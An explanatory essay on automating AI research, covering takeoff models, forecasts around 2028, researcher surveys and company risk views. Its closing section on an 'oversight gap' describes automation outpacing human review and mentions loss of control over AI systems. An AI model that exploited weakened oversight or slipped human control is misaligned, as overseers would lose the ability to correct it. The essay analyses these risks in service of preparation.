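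| Year | Machine (30% a year) | Person with tools (10% a year) | Machine's lead | Person with tools (25% a year) | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 1.00 | None |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 18% | 1.25 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.33 | 65% | 1.95 | 12% |
| 5 | 3.71 | 1.61 | 131% | 3.05 | 22% |
| 10 | 13.79 | 2.59 | 431% | 9.31 | 48% |

The gap widens in both cases, but at 25% a year the person triples her own performance in five years and stays fairly close to the machine. The person's rate of improvement matters even more if the machine starts behind. A machine that starts at half the person's level would need just over four years to catch someone who improves by 10% a year, but nearly 18 years to catch someone who improves by 25%.

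The word "gap" can mean a difference or a ratio, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a machine's capability starts at 4 and grows by 20% a year, while people's starts at 1 and grows by 30%, the levels after five years are 9.95 and 3.71. The difference has grown from 3 to about 6.2, but the ratio has fallen from 4 to about 2.7.

An organisation is the most demanding baseline, since it can divide up the work, check it and run as many AI systems as it can afford. Machines may still have the advantage in numbers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert AI researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. It would widen the gap in how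 much work gets done in a month, but it would not necessarily make any single answer better than a person's best.

### How much room is there above human level?

The gap between humans and machines in chess has been widening for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since. Handicaps measure this improvement much better than win rates do, because a program that already wins nearly every game can't win many more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a one-pawn handicap was once enough for the best human players to win again, but the programs have since extended their advantage to 2.4 pawns. The best human play must therefore be at least 2.4 pawns short of perfect.

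Chess programs' advantage over humans has grown a little more slowly recently, though it is too soon to say whether it is levelling off. Nothing in this history resembles an explosion. The advantage was also limited to chess, since becoming strong enough to give a grandmaster a two-pawn head start did not make programs better at anything else.

Most AI benchmarks, like win rates, cannot go above 100%. If people answer 90% of the questions correctly, a machine's lead can never exceed ten percentage points, even if it improves from 90% to 99% and makes only a tenth as many mistakes as before. Comparing error rates helps until most of the remaining errors are mistakes in the answer key. To find out whether a gap keeps widening, researchers need a measure without a maximum, such as time, cost or the size of a handicap.

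Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code has no maximum score. Within a year, Claude went from slightly behind what a skilled person achieves in a few hours to far ahead of it. People still lead on other parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people on optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. A single figure for the gap in AI research would hide this difference.

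Geopolitical forecasting is a good test of how much room for improvement remains, because machines have nearly caught up with the best people. Astral Codex Ten puts forecasters on a rough scale where GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI forecasting system scores about 30, professional human forecasters about 35, and the best human team between 40 and 50. Some of these numbers are guesses, and the blog warns that its calculations relied increasingly on help from AI.

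Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks people may already be close to the limit of prediction. The study found that markets predicted sports results only 3% better than simple statistical models, and film revenues only 6% better, perhaps because most of the remaining uncertainty is chance. But sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so there is less to predict in sport than in politics. By Astral Codex Ten's calculation, professional forecasters on the site Metaculus, mostly answering geopolitical questions, have removed about three times as much uncertainty as the markets in the sports study.

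The blog then estimates a ceiling for AI with three analogies. The last column shows what a forecaster at the ceiling would do with an event that skilled human forecasters had put at 50% and that then happened:

| Assumed gain of the best possible AI over the best people | Ceiling on the scale | Average probability given to the event |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the gain of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
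| As large as the gain of a star team over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the distance from top human chess to perfect play | 85 | 62% |

Even a rise from 50% to 54% in the average probability a forecaster gives to what actually happens can reflect a useful advantage. A forecaster who always gives 64% to the outcome it favours, and is right 64% of the time, averages only 54% on this measure. Yet it would win 64 out of 100 even bets on questions where people do no better than chance. The analogies are only educated guesses, but they suggest that a machine could be clearly better than every human forecaster and still be wrong very often. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI forecasters will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%.

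Results also vary with what people are forecasting. In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the researcher Felipe Csaszar compares the result with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov but notes that business foresight has no equivalent champion to beat. This makes it hard to tell whether a machine has beaten the best people or only those who took part.

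### Do gains in AI research reach other work?

A self-improvement loop needs only narrow capabilities, the ones that improve AI algorithms, so it can accelerate whatever happens to the broad ones. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues built, better algorithms raise both kinds. Whether the broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which they rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The condition has two parts:

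1. Let S be the strength of the loop, the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of new discoveries, including the effect through narrow capabilities. Efficiency accelerates by itself if S is above 1.
2. Let s be the percentage by which the same 1% gain changes the pass-through. If later gains help other work less than earlier ones did, s is negative. Broad capabilities accelerate only if S + s is above 1.

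For example, let S be 1.2, so that the loop sustains itself. The table compares a slow fall in pass-through (s = −0.1) with a faster one (s = −0.3). All growth rates start at 1:

| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Growth rate of broad capabilities, s = −0.1 | Growth rate of broad capabilities, s = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
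| 1,000 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

In the last column, AI research runs four times as fast as at the start, while everything else improves half as fast. Broad capabilities would still rise, so the gap could keep growing on tasks where machines were already ahead. But people with AI tools would find it easier to keep up, and people outside the laboratory would see a slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues give a plausible reason why the pass-through might fall. More training may be enough for AI systems to surpass people at improving algorithms, while a lack of data holds them back in other practical work. Yet their best guess is that s is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost in proportion to the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. The index measures tasks that can be scored automatically, so this trend is good evidence about those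 tasks but much weaker evidence about work that nobody can score quickly, where a shortage of data would matter most.

They also accept that the division into two kinds is too simple, since gains on easily checked tasks might eventually lead to gains on harder work. Chan and colleagues likewise think that AI could surpass people in mathematics and cyber security long before it surpasses them in general.

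DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars are the usual example of slow spillover. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the cars went through a similar cycle of better technology, more driving and better data, but over more than two decades. Mistakes on real roads are dangerous, so developers could expand the tests only gradually.

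*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the roads can't be the real limit on how fast machines learn to drive. Teenagers learn in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Machines take longer because they need far more examples, and better algorithms could reduce that number. The comparison is uneven, because teenagers have already spent well over a decade learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But it does show that the reach of automated research depends on how much experience the resulting systems need. The gains will extend to slow, risky, physical work if those systems learn from much less experience, but most will stay in fields such as programming if the systems mainly learn faster from unlimited practice.

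### When do people improve on the machine's work?

Since people can always accept the machine's work unchanged, what matters is whether their corrections improve it. Suppose that a reviewer corrects 40% of a machine's errors but also changes 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Her value depends on how good the machine already is:

| Machine alone | Errors corrected per 100 answers | Correct answers spoiled per 100 | Machine with reviewer |
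|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 3.0 | 96.4% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She stops helping when the machine's accuracy passes about 93%, because too few errors remain for her corrections to outweigh her mistakes. She can postpone this point by intervening less often. If she spoiled only 0.3% of the correct answers and still caught 40% of the errors, she would remain useful until the machine's accuracy passed 99%.

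Experiments support this reasoning. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating content than at making decisions. These experiments predate today's AI agents, so the average is out of date, but the pattern doesn't depend on a particular model. It implies that as machines overtake people on more tasks, adding a person will make results worse more often, unless people learn when to leave the AI's work unchanged.

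Teams of people and programs in chess went through both stages. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and programs, and two amateurs who consulted several programs beat grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs won because they knew when to trust each program. Programs have since become so strong that even a grandmaster can add little to their choice of moves.

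In Go, AI made the best human players better even when they played without its help, but they still fell further behind it. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of play rose markedly after strong Go programs appeared, and players tried more new moves. But AlphaGo Zero, introduced a year after Lee's defeat, beat the version he had faced by 100 games to none.

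The rules of Go define what counts as winning. In much other work, people decide what the goal is, or have information that the machine lacks, such as what a client actually wants. A person can then improve the result even when the machine is far better at carrying out the task. This advantage lasts only until the machine can get the same information, for example by asking.

### Does a more capable machine have more power?

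In the guide to their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual comparison between machines and unaided people. They argue that biology has never fixed the limits of human ability. People are special because they have mastered their tools, and AI is one of those tools. On this view, an advance in AI can make both people and machines more capable.

They also think that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where a huge number of calculations gives a machine a decisive advantage. In many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI will not be able to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The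 figures that put the best AI system slightly behind professional forecasters are compatible with the forecasting prediction, but the margin is small and Astral Codex Ten describes the systems as improving rapidly.

The AI Futures Project agrees that some uncertainty is irreducible but sees no reason why the best people today would be exactly at the limit. Forecasting methods have kept improving. Someone looking for the limit might have chosen professional pundits in 1980, the most accurate individual forecasters in 2010, and teams of those forecasters in 2020, and would have set it too low each time. This history is a strong objection to any claim that people have reached the limit, but it doesn't show that there is much room left to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept most of it, since they expect better tools and data to keep raising human performance. The two sides still disagree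 about whether a machine would beat a team of the best human forecasters with the same data and tools, and by how much.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is harder to answer with forecasting scores. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their essay's claim that once we separate capability from power, it no longer follows that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of directing AI. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor gives the continuing demand for radiologists as an example and argues that the effects of even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices.

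This is also why their essay hardly discusses recursive self-improvement. Many limits on what an AI system can do come from laws, institutions and the time people need to adopt it, and a machine can't remove these limits by improving its own design. If a hospital's rules require a doctor to approve every treatment, a machine that diagnoses twice as well still can't treat anyone by itself. The gap in capability could then become very large while the gap in power remained small.

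The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why institutions are careful by citing a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. In response, the AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. It expects AI companies to adopt new models fastest, because they face little regulation and know their own systems well.

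The survey weakens the claim that adoption has to be slow, but not the claim that people keep control. A doctor who consults a chatbot still decides on the treatment, but she has less control over it if she accepts the advice nearly every time because she can no longer judge it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that superior capability doesn't automatically bring power. But people can gradually hand over power by following advice, and a wider capability gap gives them more reason to do so while making human oversight harder.

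### Do people still count in a society of machines?

In the Science essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further and question whether a gap between "human" and "machine" intelligence makes sense. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions and that what we call human intelligence already belongs to groups. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any one person's life. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

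One view is that the next leap will come from mixed societies of people and AI agents. One person might direct many agents, one agent might serve many people, and an agent with a hard problem might copy itself, divide up the work and combine the results. On this view, machines wouldn't leave people behind, because the right comparison would be with an organisation that includes both, and its abilities would grow with those of its machines.

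Evans and Agüera y Arcas draw their most direct evidence from earlier experiments they ran with colleagues on single models. They found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 carry on something like a debate between different viewpoints before answering. When the researchers encouraged this kind of debate, the models became more accurate. Other models developed similar habits when their training rewarded only correct answers.

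These experiments support the idea that several viewpoints are better than one, but all the participants were parts of one machine, so the results don't show that any of the viewpoints has to be human. The essay's comparison with a courtroom has the same problem. A court works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. If the role is what matters, a machine can take any role it performs better than a person. Evans and colleagues want people to remain in these institutions, partly so that no single intelligence regulates itself, and they expect most of the minds in them to be non-biological. Their argument gives good reasons to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that people would make the group more capable.

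The AI Futures Project thinks that distinctions of this kind stop mattering once machines are far enough ahead. It cites a satirical 2017 paper that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. For example, size has several dimensions, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than either alone. Yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was clearly smarter than a shrew.

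The person on the train also shows how little a partner may add. Someone 1.7 metres tall makes a four-metre train about 40% taller, but adds less than 2% to a 100-metre tower. If a result is the sum of what people and machines contribute, the human share shrinks as the machines improve, even if people never get worse. People fare better when the process can't proceed without them. If an organisation needs a person's approval for every result, that person remains essential however good the machines are, but also limits how much the organisation can do. A rival without this requirement would work faster, and also better if the machines were accurate enough.

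Machines haven't reached the point in AI research as a whole where people have little to add. An experienced researcher could have improved the agents' two rejected papers by telling the agents to run larger tests before giving up on an idea. But a person has little to add when the goal is to make training code run faster and a computer can check the result within minutes.

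## What do forecasters expect?

Several forecasters predicted in 2026 that AI systems would take over most AI research around 2028, but forecasters disagree much more about what would happen next. Predicting an intelligence explosion requires estimating when AI systems will be able to do the research and how much faster progress will then be. Benchmarks and company records help with the first estimate, but the second depends on models and judgement because nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory.

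Forecasters can agree on whether AI research will soon be automated but disagree on how much that would speed up progress, or the reverse. They can also reach the same overall probability for different reasons. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, AI experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. If progress can't triple in speed without automated research, an expert who gives automation an 80% chance of arriving in time, and a tripling a 25% chance if it does, will answer 20%. An expert who gives automation a 40% chance and a tripling 50% will also answer 20%, but would need very different evidence to change their mind.

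### Four forecasts for 2028

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Chan and colleagues extrapolate to when AI could complete AI research projects that take people months. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher, and in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a probability tied to a date.

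| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A company would give up its software engineers before its AI coders | Median of mid-2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI systems complete research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | An AI system builds its successor without human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |

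The dates are close together, but the events differ. A company could reach Kokotajlo's milestone while people still chose every experiment, but Clark's leaves people nothing to do. Anyone who accepts both forecasts must expect the rest of AI research to be automated within months of coding.

Chan and colleagues' date depends on how quickly METR's time horizon grows. They assume it doubles about every three months, as it has since 2024, instead of every seven months, the earlier pace. If the horizon was 12 hours in early 2026 and doubled every three months, it would reach nearly four years of full-time work 28 months later, in mid-2028. It would reach about nine months of work if it doubled every four months, and only about five weeks if it doubled every seven months. The forecast therefore still holds if growth slows modestly, but not if it returns to the old trend. It also concerns tasks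 that AI systems complete half the time, and few laboratories would delegate a nine-month project to a system with that success rate.

OpenAI and Clark know about results that outsiders haven't seen, but they also benefit when investors believe that such systems are close. OpenAI's date is a goal with no probability attached. Clark also made a forecast about the second question, telling Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI progress would speed up in the coming years.

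Someone who expects automated coding sooner doesn't always expect AI that outperforms top experts sooner. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* held views close to those of Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, but put the first earlier and the second later, and so expected more time between them.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson combined the two questions in an early formal model, which he describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His model works as follows:

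1. It starts with a guess at the compute needed to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ calculations.
2. Better algorithms lower this requirement each year, while better chips and higher spending make training runs larger.
3. As AI becomes more valuable, companies spend more on research into chips and algorithms, and both improve faster.
4. AI systems begin to do part of this research before AGI arrives, which speeds it up again.

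The main output is the length of the "takeoff", the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The assumption that matters most is how much harder the second system is to build. Davidson's best guess was that it needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff and perhaps 100-fold. Simple division shows how much the gap matters:

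| Extra effective compute needed | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 20 times a year | Growth of 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 4.6 years | 3 years |

The argument for a small gap compares people with chimpanzees. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees may not be able to do even 20% of our tasks. Training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes only about ten times as much compute. Automating part of a job is also difficult, because its tasks depend on one another and firms usually need decades to reorganise the work. If AI improves quickly, systems that can do the whole job may arrive before firms have reorganised to use systems that can do a fifth of it.

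The argument for a large gap is that machines are better at some tasks than at others. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that brought them no closer to automating everything. AI could similarly do the tasks that suit it, such as those with plenty of data and easily checked answers, long before it could do the rest. The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out this possibility because it treats intelligence as a single quantity.

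Davidson gave these probabilities for the length of the takeoff, on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff takes less than | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI needs 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The takeoff looks slower in the second column because it is measured from an earlier point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development. The last column links the two forecasts. If AGI is easier to build than Davidson assumed, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is also faster. A low requirement for building AGI suggests a smaller gap, and it leaves companies more room to enlarge their training runs quickly by buying a larger share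 of the world's chips.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, but people still supervised that work, so the estimate is not equivalent to Davidson's 20% mark. If we counted from 2026 anyway, his figures would imply a 30% chance of fully automated AI research by 2029 and a 70% chance by 2036. Davidson called his probabilities "not robust", but even though he took fast takeoffs seriously, he left a good chance that automating the last tasks would take many years.

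### The AI Futures Project's model

Forecasters now have measurements that Davidson lacked in 2023. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's time horizons to predict when AI will fully automate coding. It then simulates the path to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the simulation's three stages, AI first automates coding, then automates research taste, and finally improves itself with little help from people.

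For the first stage, the modellers decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs and how quickly horizons will grow. Both choices matter a great deal. This table starts from 12 hours in early 2026, with a first doubling that takes four months:

| Horizon an automated coder needs | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 15 months | 13 months |
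| One year of work | 30 months | 22 months |
| Ten years of work | 43 months | 27 months |

The argument for shrinking doubling times is that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project. If that is right, the required horizon hardly affects the date, because in the last column even an infinite horizon would arrive within 40 months. If doubling times stay at four months, requiring a horizon of ten years instead of one month delays the date by more than two years. METR's data can't show whether doubling times are shrinking, because its tasks are too short to measure the newest models.

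In the model's second stage, compute for experiments is the scarce input. Once writing code takes almost no effort, a laboratory learns faster mainly by choosing better experiments. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Improved taste alone can drive an accelerating loop if m is greater than β, which again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This condition resembles r > 1, but with better taste in place of a larger workforce.

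With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 38% chance that taste alone is enough. The median run takes five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, but his own median forecast is two years and Kokotajlo's is a year and a half. Their forecasts therefore include a large adjustment for things they believe the model leaves out. Counting from Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2029 if it took a year and a half, and in 2033 if it took five years. Anyone who cites the model for the earlier date is relying on its makers' judgement.

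### How large could an explosion be?

Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who put the remaining room for software improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, also tried to estimate in the same Forethought paper how much progress a software-driven explosion would bring. Their simulations sample three inputs: how much full automation speeds up software research at the start, how strongly returns diminish, and how far software is from its physical limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

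The third input is the most speculative. Davidson asked people how software could become more efficient than the human brain and to guess how large the gains would be, and others reviewed the answers. Replying to a reader, he accepted that the uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, so very dramatic explosions deserve more probability. But the distance to the limit matters only if the loop keeps accelerating long enough to approach it. If diminishing returns or a shortage of compute stops the loop after three years' worth of progress, the outcome is the same whether the limit is 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away.

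### What surveys and interviews found

Larger groups of researchers are less confident than these modellers. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to the argument, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if machines did nearly all research and development. About half gave it at least roughly even odds. The question assumed that machines were already doing this work, so the answers cover only what would happen afterwards.

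The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and superforecasters, asked about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Still, a median date of 2050 is hard to reconcile with automated AI research in 2028 unless progress afterwards is slow. Most of these experts must therefore expect AI research to be automated later, the feedback loop to be weak, or gains to spread slowly from AI research to other work.

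Interviews reveal more of the reasoning. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry and from non-profits.

The interviewers first defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process needs no human intervention. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected AI systems to get good at coding first and gradually become autonomous developers. Predictions diverged after that point, and 16 participants doubted explosive growth to some extent because of technical constraints. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement itself.

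Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, because so much of it is a search through possible settings. A PhD student replied, in effect, that current models couldn't produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

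Participants explained the split in several ways. People inside the companies had watched models improve for years, and one recalled that many earlier arguments against further progress had proved false. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises in AI. One participant said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These explanations give reasons to discount both groups' views but don't show which group is right.

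We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme in AI safety. Recruiting this way probably helps explain why 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers also had Claude sort participants' positions into categories, and they don't report checking how often a person would have sorted them the same way.

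According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies and governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for themselves. But in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, while a fifth expected public release. By either count, many participants thought outsiders might not see the strongest systems, so forecasts that rely on public models could miss the start of an acceleration.

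### What the disagreement depends on

Forecasters disagree about the date of automation mostly because they disagree about how far benchmark results carry over to real research. If a system that completes one-year benchmark tasks can also run a laboratory's software projects, the extrapolations to 2028 are reasonable. If coping with vague goals and unfamiliar code requires a system that can complete much longer benchmark tasks, automation arrives a year or more later.

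The date also depends on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the research itself. AI Futures Project now forecasts full coding automation three to five years later than it did with its earlier model, largely because it lowered its estimate of these early speedups. Controlled studies support the lower estimate, though newer AI systems may help more than the ones studied.

Research taste, the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones, affects both forecasts. Fifteen of the 25 people in Field and colleagues' study distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was research taste. If AI systems acquire it slowly, people will stay involved in the research longer. If the systems acquire it quickly and keep improving past human level, a laboratory will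 learn more from each experiment, which will strengthen the self-improvement loop.

Compute mainly affects the second forecast, and 11 participants named it as a possible constraint. Some regarded it as an engineering problem, while others thought physical limits could prevent an explosion. A company can run more experiments by moving chips from serving customers to research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might produce research worth $1 million in salaries, which would give companies a strong reason to do this. But a company can move half its chips only once, and it loses the revenue that would have paid for more chips.

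Forecasts for the period after automation differ most because of their assumptions about r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold pace within about a year and a half assumes that r stays near 1.4. Someone who thinks r is 0.8 can accept every date in the table for 2028 and still expect progress to slow after the initial boost from automation.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

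*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, has a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence all arriving within months of each other in 2027. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, a milestone predicted for two years after publication would take three years and arrive in spring 2028, close to Kokotajlo's current median forecast for automated coding.

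In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo, the lead author, therefore thought there was about an even chance that events would take longer. Lifland says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, but it was never meant as a list of the most likely events. Each added detail made the whole scenario less likely, but also gave readers something specific to check.

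The same forecasters later erred in the other direction. Within about three months of the longer timelines of December 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, partly because of the switch to METR's revised time horizons. A later update from AI Futures Project in 2026 shortened the timelines only slightly. Regular updates are good practice, but a forecast that moves by more than a year in one quarter is too uncertain to justify planning around a particular date.

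People who relied on the older, slower trend have forecast time horizons less accurately. When Field and colleagues conducted their interviews, the best models could complete tasks of about two hours, and one participant guessed that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. About half a year later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the figure would have been only about four hours. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

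Davidson's expectation that AI would automate AI research before most other work has held up well so far. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, while most executives elsewhere report no effect on productivity. However, these results and the benchmarks only test forecasts of how quickly AI systems learn to do research tasks, and both cautious and bold forecasters have sometimes been wrong about that. Forecasts of what happens after full automation have no track record, so a forecaster who was right about coding agents may still be wrong about an intelligence explosion.

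## How do safety researchers and AI companies judge the risk?

Many safety researchers treat automated AI research as a severe risk, and so do the companies trying to achieve it. Their main worry is that AI could advance faster than people can notice mistakes, correct them and prepare for what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies, but each company decides for itself whether it has crossed them.

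In September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that an intelligence explosion could leave society too little time to adapt, weaken human oversight of AI, and erode the checks that stop any one group from gaining too much power. They call these effects uncertain but think the stakes are high enough to justify preparing now. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

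### Less time to adapt

Most of the dangers Chan and colleagues list could arise without an intelligence explosion. AI progress at its present pace could lead to cyber attacks, biological attacks, disrupted labour markets and loss of control over AI systems. The group cites earlier work on these dangers, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is also Bengio. The group itself argues that an explosion would bring the dangers forward by years, leaving less time to build defences or to agree not to develop certain systems.

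Speed matters most where defence depends more on slow physical work than attack does. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Suppose a country needs two years to design its defences against new viruses and two more to build factories and train staff. If dangerous AI systems are six years away, the country will be ready two years early. If an intelligence explosion brings those systems within one year and AI also makes the design work ten times as fast, preparation still takes 2.2 years, and the country is more than a year late.

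Chan and colleagues think cyber attack and defence could keep pace with each other because both are mostly digital. But defenders still have to install the fixes. In its first weeks, a project using Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck has already shifted from finding such flaws to fixing them fast enough.

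The need for physical work also limits what an intelligence explosion could do. Even AI systems that generally surpassed people would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. Attackers face some of these delays too. The order in which AI gains abilities may matter as much as the speed. For example, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster progress could make people safer if AI learned to predict when and how attackers might strike before it learned to help them build weapons.

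### Weaker oversight and inherited flaws

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight a laboratory needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight and by making it harder to achieve. AI systems produce more code and experiments for people to check, and each decision matters more if the next model is a bigger step. At the software company that tried to double its output, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of the changes. A laboratory may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

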